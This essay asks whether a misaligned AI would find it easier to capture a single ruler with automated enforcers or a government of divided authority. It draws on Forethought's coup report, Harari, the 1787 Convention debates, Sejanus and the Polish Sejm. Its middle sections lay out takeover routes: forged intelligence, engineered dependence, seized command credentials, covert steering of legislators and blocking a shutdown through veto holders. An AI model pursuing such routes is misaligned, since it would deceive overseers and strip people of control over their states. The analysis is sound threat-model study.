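# Capturing One Ruler or Many Officials: How Concentrated Power Changes the Risk of AI Takeover

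## What it would mean for an AI to capture a ruler or a government

In an AI takeover, an AI system gains lasting control of a state against the will of the people who governed it. This has never happened. Researchers who study the possibility usually start with a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and ask how it could gain power. It might build its own forces, but if it could steer the people in charge of a state, it would gain the use of existing soldiers, police and tax offices, and a population used to obeying.

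This steering is called capture, which means getting a person, body or system that holds authority to use that authority for someone else's ends. Capture is older than computers and often small in scale. A planning officer who approves one building as a favour to a developer has been captured for that one decision, and a successor may be able to reverse it. For capture to amount to takeover, the control has to last.

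How hard it would be for an AI to capture a ruler or a government depends partly on the AI and partly on the state. Security engineers use the term "attack surface" for all the people, systems and channels through which an attacker could gain influence. A head of government's attack surface includes advisers, the software that sorts briefings, and the network that carries orders to military bases.

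An AI trying to capture a state would face a very different target depending on whether one ruler decides alone or authority is divided. Under a single ruler, that person's orders settle what the state does, no other body can block them, and automated enforcers (AI-run police, military and administrative systems) carry them out in place of people. Under divided authority, agencies, courts and legislatures must agree to an act or can block it. Such a state has many vetoes, where a veto is the power of one person or body to stop an act that others support. Real countries fall somewhere between the two. Dictators have ministers and rivals, and elected presidents can do a good deal by decree.

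### One order, two governments

Suppose a state owns several thousand armed drones, and its defence ministry already uses a misaligned AI as a planning assistant. The AI seeks an order that would put the drones under its management, letting it assign their missions and decide which of them fly. On paper, the change could look like a routine reorganisation to save money and speed up decisions.

With one ruler and automated enforcers, the ruler is the only person who has to approve the order. The command system, meaning the software and procedures between the ruler and the enforcers, confirms that the order came from the ruler and passes it to the drones, which then accept their new manager. Very few people could interrupt this. The ruler could refuse, or could reverse the order later if the drones still accept the ruler's commands. If the ruler still employs human technicians, one who maintains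 the command system might notice something odd. The enforcers could reject the order only if someone had trained them to reject orders of that kind, and a ruler has little reason to want that.

The same order takes much longer to carry out when authority is divided. The United States offers a real parallel, although it involves a military commander instead of an AI. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to start operating by 1 October 2027. Before then, Pentagon officials must consult Congress about the command's powers and recommend a commander to the president. Congress can also block the plan, because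 a new command of this type must be authorised by statute.

Congress can also regulate the weapons themselves. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill with a section on autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that human operators be able to supervise these systems, intervene in or stop their actions, and take manual control. It would also require the military to record how the systems select targets. An order giving an AI full management of the drones would conflict with such a law, and a judge, a military lawyer or an officer could cite that conflict as a reason to refuse.

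Some of these checks are weaker than an organisation chart suggests. The two officials running the drone project wrote that if Congress passes no legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so part of the change might go ahead without a vote. A Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but the Arms Control Association points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The testing office that would check the drones under the Senate draft faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. An AI that could find enough gaps like these would not have to win over every institution with a formal say to get the order it wanted.

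### Why dictators have needed other people

Until now, even a dictator has needed soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and a workforce to keep the economy going. Those people can refuse, stall or change sides. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from this dependence on other people and describes human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to find a regiment that will do it, and has to trust the other regiments to stay in barracks.

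AI staff loyal to one person would remove that check. A ruler has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, whereas a developer could train an entire AI workforce to obey a single individual. The report describes how this could happen without anyone planning a coup. In its scenario, tension with a rival power is rising, and a military buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, presses for robots that obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some circumstances. The robots would not have to make up the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept everyone else from intervening.

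Developers could train military AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal by default, and they expect pressure to make military systems obey the law. An AI soldier might refuse an unlawful order more reliably than a frightened conscript. But they worry that people may not trust an AI to judge what is lawful, which would sometimes mean disagreeing with a general who insists that the order is fine. The military AI systems of early 2025 followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for the legality of those instructions. The whole argument is a forecast, which assumes that AI will surpass top human experts at tasks such as strategic planning and weapons development, and that armed forces and ministries will have deployed it widely.

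The report is mostly about humans who seize power. The consequence for a misaligned AI follows in one step: if the enforcers do whatever the ruler orders, whoever captures the ruler gets the enforcers as well. No colonel stands in between to ask why the drones have a new manager. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued from this kind of concentration that an AI would find a dictatorship easier to take over than a democracy. (The loyal staff might also be misaligned themselves, or secretly loyal to someone else, and then the ruler was never really in command.)

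### How much enforcement machines do in late 2026

No state has a fully automated enforcement apparatus. It is hard to say how close any state has come because, as Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons." It helps to ask separately whether machines have replaced soldiers and whether people still decide what those machines do.

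The war in Ukraine has brought fast progress on the first. Ukrainian ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to official figures in Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). The commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps told Reuters that the corps plans to replace about a third of its front-line fighters with robots by the end of the year, as reported in InternetUA's *50 тисяч місій за пів року* (2026).

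Robots can fight as well as carry loads. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how three aerial drones and two ground vehicles with heavy machine guns killed a five-man Russian squad near Dobropillya, with no Ukrainian troops present. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated a larger Ukrainian attack, which used 28 armed ground robots and no soldiers.

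Human operators controlled the machines at Dobropillya from a distance, and an operator who thinks an order is criminal can still refuse to carry it out. Remote control therefore keeps a human check on orders, though it may leave fewer people to exercise it.

Killings in which no person chose the target remain rare. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy has described a test near Bakhmut, about two years ago, in which a swarm of ten drones attacked whatever their software identified as a target in a set area. At least two soldiers died, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. The test was a one-off, and a Ukrainian commander quoted in InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous drones and that people always make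 the key decisions.

In July 2026 a Russian drone with no link to an operator failed to clear a building in Zaporizhzhia and exploded near people who were sheltering, killing three civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that people had still chosen the category of target, propane tanks at a petrol station.

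Policing has changed less. Police in many countries use software to match faces and read number plates, but officers still make the arrests. No ruler today could round up opponents without human help. Claims about capturing a fully automated state therefore rest on theory, history and experiments with ordinary people.

### Four ways to capture an authority

An AI could try to get the drone order in at least four ways, which differ in how much the target understands about what is happening.

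The AI could bargain by offering something in return. A ruler might get early warning of plots, and a legislator facing a hard election might get the best campaign strategist in the country. The target knowingly agrees to the trade, even if it later turns out to mean giving up more than expected.

Deception works by planting false beliefs. The AI reports that three generals mean to turn the drones on the palace, and forges messages as evidence. The ruler still wants to stay in power, and he signs because he believes the report. Forethought raises a version of this in which AI systems secretly loyal to one person give that person's opponents misleading technical and strategic advice.

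Dependence is slower and may involve no lie. The AI controls what the target sees and can do. It writes the summaries, drafts the orders and reports back on how they were carried out. A ruler who asks how to defend the border receives three plans, and in all three the AI manages the drones. Each plan may be sound, and others are possible, but nobody left in the ministry could write one. A legislature or a court could end up in the same position if its members all came to rely on one assistant.

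An AI can seize the command system without controlling the ruler. It could steal the credentials the ruler uses to sign orders, or alter the software that checks them, so that drones receive a valid-looking instruction that no human gave. Automated enforcers obey whatever the command system passes to them, so the definition of capture has to cover systems as well as people. Forethought treats hacking as a separate route to a coup, in which an attacker with far better cyber skills than anyone else disables some military systems and takes control of others. It adds that militaries are already vulnerable to cyberattack, but that in 2025 their systems were neither autonomous nor widespread enough for a coup by hacking. Human soldiers make this kind of attack less effective, because a brigadier who receives a forged order may question it or refuse to carry it out.

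An attacker could combine these, for instance by using a ruler's dependence to reach the command system, but they are worth keeping separate because the evidence on them is so uneven. Economists and political scientists have studied bribery for decades, and their findings bear mainly on bargaining: who takes bribes, for how much, and how the total cost changes when a briber needs several officials to sign off. We can infer little from them about whether the same officials would recognize a forged intelligence report, since a judge who refuses every bribe may still be quite easy to fool. The findings are almost useless for understanding seizure, because the official never receives an offer.

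### Making a state act, and keeping it from acting

The drone order is something the AI wants to happen. A misaligned AI may have the more modest aim of preventing an inquiry, a new safety law or an order to shut it down. Under a single ruler, the two aims require much the same thing, because one person decides both. Under divided authority, the AI needs only a single veto holder to block an act, but to cause one it has to win over or get around everyone whose agreement the act requires.

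One diplomatic example of blocking came in November 2026, when the 128 states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had to decide whether to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, and opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, was enough to keep negotiations from starting, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference agreed to two more years of expert drafting and put off deciding whether the resulting text will be binding.

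How hard it is for an AI to capture a government therefore depends heavily on which acts need agreement. Suppose the AI already manages the drones, and a legislature, a court and a ministry must all consent before anyone can shut it down. The AI then needs only one ally, in any of the three, to block the shutdown. If each of them can shut it down alone, the AI has to control all three.

Forethought suggests that orders to large groups of autonomous weapons should take effect only after several people have approved them, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. It also suggests that humans hold a remote off-switch, hard-coded so that it does not depend on what the AI has learned. A ruler could install the same switch, but if only the ruler can press it, it offers little protection against an AI that has captured the ruler.

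## The case that one ruler is the easier target

On 20 July 1787 the delegates drafting the United States Constitution debated whether anyone should be able to remove a president before his term ended. Some feared that a foreign king would bribe him. One delegate, James Madison, thought this danger was greater for a president than for a legislature, and people who think one ruler is the easier target still rely on his reasons.

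In his notes, *Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, Madison records his warning that a president might lose his faculties, use the office for theft or oppression, or betray the country to foreign powers. He thought it unlikely that most members of an assembly would do so at the same time. Many would be too honest to take a bribe, and those who took one would find it hard to act together. If a few members were corrupted, the rest would keep the assembly faithful. With a single man in charge, corruption was "more within the compass of probable events", and it could be fatal to the republic.

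The argument is partly that a briber has to corrupt more people to capture an assembly than to capture a president, and partly that corrupt legislators have to coordinate. A corrupt president can keep the secret to himself, but a corrupt legislator who wants to pass a bill for France has to find out which colleagues have also sold their votes, and each time he asks, an honest one might hear of it.

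Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania at first wanted to strike out the impeachment clause because a president "can do no criminal act without coadjutors, who may be punished". A president with automated enforcers would need far fewer coadjutors, or helpers, and perhaps none.

Morris changed his mind during the debate because of the risk of bribery. "Charles II. was bribed by Louis XIV," he said, even though a king of England practically owns the whole kingdom and so ought to be the last person to sell it. A president who held office for only a few years, he argued, would have much less to lose. The convention kept the clause by eight states to two. However, Alexander Hamilton, another delegate, later argued that republics were more open to foreign corruption than monarchies.

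Benjamin Franklin described a more recent case. During the war that had just ended, France and Holland had arranged for their fleets to meet, but the Dutch ships never came. People began to suspect the Dutch head of state, the Prince of Orange. He could not be impeached and nobody held a regular inquiry, so he stayed in office, and the suspicion split the country into hostile parties whether or not anyone had bribed him.

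### What Louis XIV bought from Charles II

The best known of Charles's bargains with Louis is the secret Treaty of Dover, signed in 1670. Charles promised to declare himself a Catholic, at a time of his choosing, and to join Louis in a war against the Dutch Republic. Louis promised two million livres for the declaration and three million a year for the war. He also offered 6,000 French soldiers in case Charles's Protestant subjects rebelled. England would receive some Dutch coastal territory if the allies won.

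Very few people had to know about the promise on religion, and only two of Charles's five leading ministers did. All five then signed a second treaty that left the promise out, and the other three believed this was the real agreement.

Charles went to war as he had promised, attacking the Dutch in 1672. That year he also suspended the laws that penalised Catholics and Protestant dissenters. But he needed Parliament to pay for the fighting, and in 1673 it made him withdraw the suspension and barred Catholics from public office. By early 1674 he was so short of money that he made peace while Louis fought on. He never made the promised public declaration that he was a Catholic. He joined the Catholic Church on his deathbed in 1685, and historians still disagree about whether he had ever meant to keep that promise.

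Much of this supports Madison. Louis changed English foreign policy by dealing in secret with one man and a few of his servants, and Parliament, which was not party to the deal, cut the war short. But Charles was willing to take Louis's money largely because Parliament controlled taxation and kept him poor. A ruler whom no other body could block would need a foreign subsidy less, though he could deliver far more in return for one.

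In the late 1670s Louis's ambassador also paid several opposition members of the House of Commons, who wanted to disband Charles's army and bring down his chief minister. Both aims suited France. In 1681 Louis promised Charles another subsidy. The money helped him manage without parliamentary taxes, and he never called another Parliament.

### Harari's argument about dictators and AI

Yuval Noah Harari has applied similar reasoning to AI. His book *Nexus* (2024) treats governments as information networks. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema, he describes a dictatorship as a network with one hub that receives all the information and issues all the orders. Whoever controls the person at the hub controls the state. In a democracy, many decisions never pass through the centre, and elections, courts and a free press can correct the centre's mistakes.

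In *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview with the Romanian news site Spotmedia, Harari argues that even if an AI learned to manipulate a US president, it might face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups. To take over an authoritarian state, he says, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". He has made the same case in an essay for WIRED.

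Harari also told Noema that autocrats tend to be extremely paranoid, and that the courts of sultans and Chinese emperors always had concubines, eunuchs and counsellors who knew how to exploit this. An autocrat's greatest fear is a subordinate who becomes more powerful than he is. By Harari's count, generals, governors and relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no democratic revolution ever toppled one.

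An AI adviser could be a subordinate of this kind. It would also be harder to discipline. A dictator keeps human officials in line through fear but, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus*, threats of punishment do not work on bots. Harari concludes that dictators are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield".

The argument about the hub does not depend on the argument about paranoia. Even if a ruler is calm and well informed, an AI would need only that one person's approval. The claim about paranoia has less support. Harari's count of emperors includes those who were murdered as well as those who were manipulated, and an AI seeking control of the drones would gain little from killing a ruler unless it could also choose the successor. He does not compare autocrats with presidents and prime ministers, who also have advisers and fears. He told Noema that manipulating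 a paranoid Putin would be "like stealing candy from a baby", but nobody has tested how easily an AI could manipulate a head of state.

### Whether an AI could be the one doing the capturing

Some readers reject the idea that an AI could manipulate anyone on its own initiative. Barcelona City Council's *Nexus* (2025), a review in the council's magazine, argues that Harari gives AI "an agency and intent that it does not actually possess". The reviewer sees AI as a tool that depends on goals set by humans, and compares an AI without such a goal to a computer in screensaver mode. The reviewer thinks the danger is that people will misuse AI, and that they can manage this danger as they have managed nuclear weapons. If the reviewer is right, an AI could help capture a ruler only on behalf of a human.

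Harari repeated his position, without defending it, in January 2026 remarks at Davos reported in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*. He called AI an agent that can learn and make decisions by itself, and compared it to a knife that decides whether to cut salad or commit murder.

Harari gave a better answer to Spotmedia, where he discussed Facebook's part in the violence in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. Facebook had given its algorithms the goal of keeping people on the site for longer. Trial and error led the algorithms to promote hatred and outrage, which did this best, and they recommended videos full of conspiracy theories about the Rohingya minority. Facebook's own researchers estimated that its algorithm auto-played 53 percent of the videos people in Myanmar watched. Harari believes the hatred it spread contributed to the massacre of the Rohingya.

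People set the goal for Facebook's algorithm, as the Barcelona reviewer says they must, but nobody chose the means. The same could be true of a misaligned AI. If a ministry told an AI to keep the border secure, the AI might try to get control of the drones because that would help. It would not need feelings or ambitions, and Harari accepts that AI has no emotions. The Facebook example shows only that a harmless-looking goal can lead to harmful behaviour, since the algorithm was not trying to gain power. Deceiving a ruler over months would also take planning, but AI agents now choose their own steps on long tasks, so the reviewer's claim that AI cannot make independent decisions is out of date.

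### Tiberius and Sejanus

Harari's main historical example is Tiberius, the Roman emperor from AD 14 to 37. In an excerpt from the book posted on the website Newwz Space, he writes that the easiest way for an AI to seize power is by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius".

Sejanus, who commanded the emperor's bodyguard, the Praetorian Guard, ingratiated himself with the real Tiberius. Presciuttini describes in *Sejanus* how he rose from an obscure family to become one of the emperor's closest advisers. After Tiberius's son Drusus died, Sejanus began to persecute anyone who might become a rival. He made this easier by feeding the emperor's paranoia and persuading him to retire to Capri.

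The Roman historian Tacitus, writing about ninety years later, calls Sejanus the origin and cause of Tiberius's turn to tyranny. He says Sejanus wanted the emperor out of Rome because Sejanus would then decide who could visit him and, since soldiers carried the emperor's letters, would handle most of them. An AI that sorted a ruler's briefings and messages would be in much the same position.

Other details in Tacitus suggest that Tiberius was not a puppet. In AD 25 Sejanus asked to marry Drusus's widow, and Tiberius refused. Most of the historians Tacitus had read credited Sejanus with Tiberius's move to Capri, but Tiberius stayed away from Rome for six years after Sejanus died, so Tacitus suspected that the emperor had wanted to leave anyway.

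In AD 31 the Roman emperor Tiberius destroyed his adviser Sejanus. The ancient historian Josephus writes that Antonia, the emperor's sister-in-law, got a letter to him on Capri warning of a plot. Sejanus, meanwhile, expected the Senate to grant him the authority that would make him co-ruler, and the senators cheered him when they met to hear a message from the emperor. *My Sejanus*, an article from the US National Endowment for the Humanities, describes how Tiberius's letter alternated between unrelated business and mild criticism of Sejanus, and how senators began to move away from him. The letter ended with a request to put him under guard.

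The Senate had Sejanus executed the same day. Cassius Dio, who wrote the fullest surviving account almost two centuries later, adds that Tiberius had secretly given command of the Guard to another officer, Macro. Macro sent the guardsmen back to their camp and used the city's night watch to surround the Senate.

Tiberius could remove Sejanus because Sejanus had not cut him off completely. Antonia could still get a letter to him, Macro was willing to act, and the night watch took orders from someone else. If a single AI had carried all the emperor's mail and managed all his troops, he would have had none of this help.

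Sejanus's fall also complicates Harari's point about paranoia. Sejanus had used the emperor's suspicions against his own rivals, and Antonia then used the same suspicions against him. A paranoid ruler may be easy to influence, but the next person to reach him can influence him too. That makes him hard to control for long, and an AI needs lasting control to take over.

### Why leaders with few supporters sell cheaply

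Charles and Sejanus are only two cases, and people remember them because they are dramatic. Political scientists have looked for the same pattern in foreign aid data, using selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The winning coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy, or a few dozen officers in a military regime.

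Suppose a foreign government wants to build a military base that the local population would hate. The leader can agree and stay in power as long as the members of the winning coalition get enough in return to stay loyal. Everyone outside the coalition gets nothing for putting up with the base, but they cannot remove the leader. If the coalition has *W* members and each wants compensation worth *c*, the deal has to bring in at least *W* × *c*. If each member wants $10,000, that comes to $5 million for a coalition of 500 and $50 billion for a coalition of five million. These figures are only an illustration, and a leader with a large coalition would more likely spend the money on roads or schools than on individual payments.

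Coalition members in a dictatorship also have reason to accept a poor deal, because those who desert the leader would probably be left out of the next coalition. If a challenger could choose a new coalition of *W* members from anyone in a selectorate of *S*, a deserter has roughly a *W*/*S* chance of a place in it. For a coalition of 500 in a selectorate of five million, that is one in 10,000.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested these ideas in two papers. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2007) used figures from the US Agency for International Development for the decades after the Second World War. Poor countries whose leaders depended on small coalitions were more likely to receive American aid, but among the countries that received it, those with larger coalitions got more. The theory predicts both results, because leaders with more supporters to satisfy demand more aid for a concession,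 and donors more often decide that the concession is not worth it. *A Political Economy of Aid* (2009) extended the test to aid from wealthy OECD countries between 1960 and 2001. The results again fitted the theory, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith concluded that these donors had little humanitarian motive.

The evidence is indirect. Nobody can count every government's essential supporters, so the two researchers estimated coalition size with an index based on features of each country's political institutions, such as how openly it chose its leader. Aid records show how much money a government received but rarely show what it gave up in return.

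If the theory is right, automated enforcers would make a ruler cheaper to buy. Officers and police chiefs belong to a dictator's winning coalition because he needs them to use force. If machines did their work, the coalition might shrink to a few technicians, and a buyer would have to satisfy hardly anyone besides the ruler.

But a leader who wants above all to stay in office will not sell everything cheaply. He may readily trade away a vote at the United Nations or a stretch of coast, but no payment for control of the drones that keep him in power is worth much to him if the buyer can then remove him. Aid donors also have to keep paying, since a leader can often reverse a concession when the money stops. The aid data therefore suggest that an AI could buy particular policies from a dictator quite cheaply. To get the drone order, it would probably have to deceive him about what he was signing,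 or make him so dependent on its help that he no longer saw the order as a risk. Studies of foreign aid do not measure how easy that would be.

### What has to be true for the argument to work

An AI that captures a ruler gains only as much power as the ruler has. Harari writes in the prologue to *Nexus* that power always comes from cooperation between large numbers of humans. Dictators today still need that cooperation, just as Charles II needed Parliament, which would not pay for his war. The argument that one ruler is the easier target is therefore stronger for a future automated state than for any existing dictatorship.

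The ruler also has to listen to the AI. Harari has said that the only thing missing for an algorithmic takeover is for "the people higher up to develop enough trust in the algorithm". A ruler who trusts nobody may not trust an algorithm either. Harari advises dictators not to rush to embrace AI, and a ruler who took this advice would be a difficult target.

Rulers may also learn to resist manipulation. Electe's newsletter article *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong* argues that Harari wrongly treats people as passive, because those who learn how manipulation works become harder to manipulate. The article is about the general public, but a dictator who has survived twenty years of palace intrigue has probably had more practice at resisting manipulation than most people.

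A dictator has a strong motive to use AI to govern. Harari argues that the Soviet Union fell behind partly because its central officials could not process all the information they received, and that AI might remove this weakness. A ruler who wants to control everything himself needs help reading reports, and the more he relies on an AI for this, the less he can check what it tells him. SuperSummary also describes a risk that regimes which already treat their leader as infallible will come to have the same faith in AI.

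The case for divided authority depends on officials being independent, so that swaying one does not make it more likely that another is swayed. Madison assumed something close to this when he relied on the sound members of an assembly to outweigh the corrupt ones. He also assumed that corrupt members would have to hold risky conversations to organise themselves. An AI that advised many legislators could remove that need by doing the organising for them. It could give each one a different reason to vote for the drone order, without any of them knowing that it was working on the others.

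The institutions on Harari's list are not fully independent of one another either. A US president leads a party with members in Congress and nominates Supreme Court justices. All of them take part in the same public debate, as do governors and journalists. Harari told Spotmedia that democracy collapses if bots and algorithms supply most of the voices in that debate.

An elected leader can also weaken the other institutions after taking office. Harari cites Russia and Venezuela, where voters gave power to someone who then refused to give it up, and he notes that elections are easy to manipulate once the government controls the courts and the media. An AI that had captured an elected president might therefore help the president sideline Congress and the courts instead of having to win them over one by one, much as French money helped Charles II rule without a Parliament.

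## The case that many officials are easier to corrupt

Less than five months after Madison and Morris worried about a bribed president, Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 22* that foreign money was a greater danger to republics than to kingdoms. The essay was published on 14 December 1787 in a newspaper series urging New Yorkers to ratify the new constitution. Hamilton favored republics, but he acknowledged that they "afford too easy an inlet to foreign corruption".

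### What a king has to lose

In Hamilton's view, a hereditary monarch has such a large personal stake in the state that a foreign power can hardly offer him enough to make up for what he would lose by betraying it. An elected official, who has risen from the mass of citizens, has only a small stake in it. A bribe can easily be worth more than that stake, and it takes unusual virtue to refuse.

A ruler who signs the drone order gives up the weapons that keep him in power. But if a member of a parliamentary defence committee votes for it, she loses only one citizen's share of the country's security, and a safe seat or a well-paid job might more than make up for that.

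Hamilton cited the Dutch Republic, where neighbouring kingdoms had bought deputies. He recalled a letter in which the Earl of Chesterfield hinted that an important negotiation depended on getting one deputy a major's commission. Hamilton also cited Sweden, where France and England took turns buying the political parties, so openly that it disgusted the whole nation. He thought this was a main reason the Swedish king was able to make himself absolute in a single day, without violence.

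Charles II is an obvious exception, and Hamilton allowed for a few. A bigger problem is that Hamilton's argument concerns heredity more than numbers. An elected president is one person but has no more hereditary stake than a senator. A dictator who seized power last year and expects a coup next year might settle for a comfortable exile. Hamilton also compares the price of bribing one king with the price of bribing one deputy, but Madison's point was that a briber has to pay many deputies, who together may cost more than the king.

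### How a few officials can tie a state's hands

Hamilton answered the point about numbers, at least for cases where the briber wants to stop something. Under the Articles of Confederation, which the new constitution would replace, each of the thirteen states had one vote in Congress, and the most important decisions needed nine. He imagined the country fighting a war alongside an ally and needing peace, while the ally wanted the war to continue and bribed members of Congress to prolong it. The ally would have to win over seven states to block peace if peace required seven votes, but only five if it required nine.

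Hamilton writes that people who insist on large majorities feel safe because nothing improper is likely to pass, but they forget how much harm an enemy can do by blocking what is necessary.

He also saw that a minority able to block decisions can use that power to get what it wants. Public business has to go ahead somehow, so a majority that cannot override a stubborn minority ends up accepting its terms. A misaligned AI with a few loyal legislators could have them hold up the whole defence budget until everyone else accepted one extra clause about who manages the drones. The AI would then get its clause without having won over most of the people who voted for it.

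### The veto in the Polish parliament

Hamilton complained that Congress had often been in the position of the Polish parliament, the Sejm, where one vote could stop everything. Any deputy to the Sejm could end a session by objecting, which also cancelled every law the session had already passed. This rule, called the liberum veto, rested on the belief that all nobles were equal, so no majority could overrule one of them.

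In January 1719 Augustus II, who ruled both Poland and Saxony, signed a treaty in Vienna with the Habsburg emperor and the ruler of Hanover. His allies promised to help him get Russian troops out of Poland, but the Polish clauses needed the approval of the Sejm, Poland's parliament. Perłakowski (2021), in *Between Liberty and Crisis*, describes how the Russian and Prussian envoys blocked that approval by winning over Poland's top military commanders, who resented recent limits on their powers. A quarrel over who should command the army's foreign contingents was the pretext for wrecking the session, which broke up in February 1720 without approving the treaty.

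That same month Russia and Prussia signed a declaration that they would keep Poland out of the Vienna treaty and preserve the "liberties" of its nobles, including the veto. Both were absolute monarchies, and they defended the nobles' veto because it kept Poland weak. Kordel (2017), in *The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth in Eighteen-Century Alliance Treaties*, traces similar promises through half a century of agreements. A settlement of 1717 had limited the Polish army to 24,000 men, and plans to enlarge it failed in one session of parliament after another. In the thirty-year reign of the next king, Augustus III, only the session of 1736 passed any laws.

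One bribe came to light during the session of 1744. According to The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, a deputy named Wilczewski visited the Prussian envoy, Wallenrodt, about some local business and accepted cash to help dissolve the Sejm. He then changed his mind, threw the money down in the middle of the chamber, revealed the plot and named other deputies as participants. Some admitted that Wallenrodt had approached them too. Others were innocent, and The Gazette suggested that Wallenrodt had given Wilczewski their names to set the deputies against one another.

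The session passed nothing, even after a deputy's public confession, and historians disagree about who was responsible. Perłakowski blames Russia, while Anisimov, in *Российские планы на сейме Речи Посполитой 1744 г*, finds that the Russian government at first favored a larger Polish army because it wanted allies against Prussia. False accusations may work as well as bribes for an attacker who only wants to stop a parliament from acting.

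Foreign envoys did not always succeed. In 1724 the king came to terms with the commanders before the Russians could use them again, and in 1726 the session survived because the Prussian and Russian envoys failed to work together. Some sessions also failed without foreigners being behind it, as in 1754, when the Czartoryski family broke up the Sejm to protect its share of a large estate.

Getting the Sejm to act was much harder than stopping it from acting. To get the Sejm's approval for the partition of 1793, in which Russia and Prussia took large parts of the country, Russia first had to win a war. It then convened a session under special rules that suspended the veto, and used threats as well as bribes to get the vote.

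The Polish case therefore supports Hamilton's point about obstruction, and does so under the most extreme rule possible. It is weaker evidence on whether authority should be divided at all. Hamilton proposed letting majorities decide, and he never suggested putting a king in charge.

### Why checks can make a president cheaper to bribe

Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) give a newer argument in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, which applies even when the briber wants a government to act. They wanted to explain why voters in several Latin American countries had chosen to remove limits on their presidents. They argue that checks stop a president from enriching himself, and that a president who gains little from office is cheap to bribe.

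In their model, a poor majority elects a president and a legislator. The government taxes incomes and hands out the proceeds, but politicians can divert some of the money to themselves, which economists call rents. A politician cares about his own money and about the income of the group he comes from, in this case the poor. He maximises α*v*(*R* + *b*) + (1 − α)*U*, where *R* is his rents, *b* is any bribe, *U* is the income of a typical poor citizen, and α is the weight he puts on himself. The function *v* rises more and more slowly, so each extra dollar matters less to him than the one before. The rich cannot win elections, but with probability *q* they organise and offer bribes.

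Without checks, the president decides everything, including how much he keeps as rents. With checks, he still sets taxes and payments to citizens, but the legislator can change how the two politicians split the rents. The legislator would take them all, and the president knows this, so he leaves none and spends the whole budget on the poor.

In a hypothetical example, the government raises $100 million by taxing the rich. The president gets one point of satisfaction for every million dollars that reaches the poor. He also gets satisfaction from money he keeps for himself, equal to six times the square root of the amount in millions, so the first million he keeps is worth six points and the tenth is worth slightly less than one.

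Without checks, he keeps $9 million and gives the poor $91 million. At that point, he values another dollar for the poor as much as another dollar for himself. The rich would like him to give the poor $18 million less and use the money to lower taxes on the rich. He would lose 18 points by agreeing, and because he already has $9 million, it would take a $27 million bribe to make up for the loss. The rich have no reason to pay that much to save $18 million.

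With checks, he keeps nothing and the poor get the full $100 million. Now a bribe of only $9 million is worth 18 points to him. The rich pay it because it saves them $18 million.

| | President keeps | Bribe | The poor receive | The rich pay in taxes and bribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $9m | none | $91m | $100m |
| Checks, no bribery | none | none | $100m | $100m |
| Checks and bribery | none | $9m | $82m | $91m |

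The poor are best off with a checked president whom nobody bribes, and worst off with a checked president whom the rich have bribed. If they think the chance of bribery is more than one half, they do better on average by removing the checks and letting the president take $9 million for himself.

In the same model, adding an official can also reduce the harm from corruption, even if that official takes bribes. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a court that detects every bribe but takes bribes itself. The rich then have to compensate both the judge and the president for every dollar they take from the poor, so they take less. In the example, if the judge has the same tastes as the president, each gets $2.25 million and the poor lose $9 million instead of $18 million. A court that cannot be bribed protects the poor better still, because it prevents any bribe it can detect.

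Selectorate theory, in which leaders with few supporters sell their policies cheaply, doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that an unchecked president is expensive to bribe. The theory is mostly about concessions that matter little to the leader personally, such as a foreign base, whereas the briber in Acemoglu and colleagues' model wants something the president himself cares about. A ruler cares about his drones in the same way, so an AI that could only bargain would probably find him expensive to bribe.

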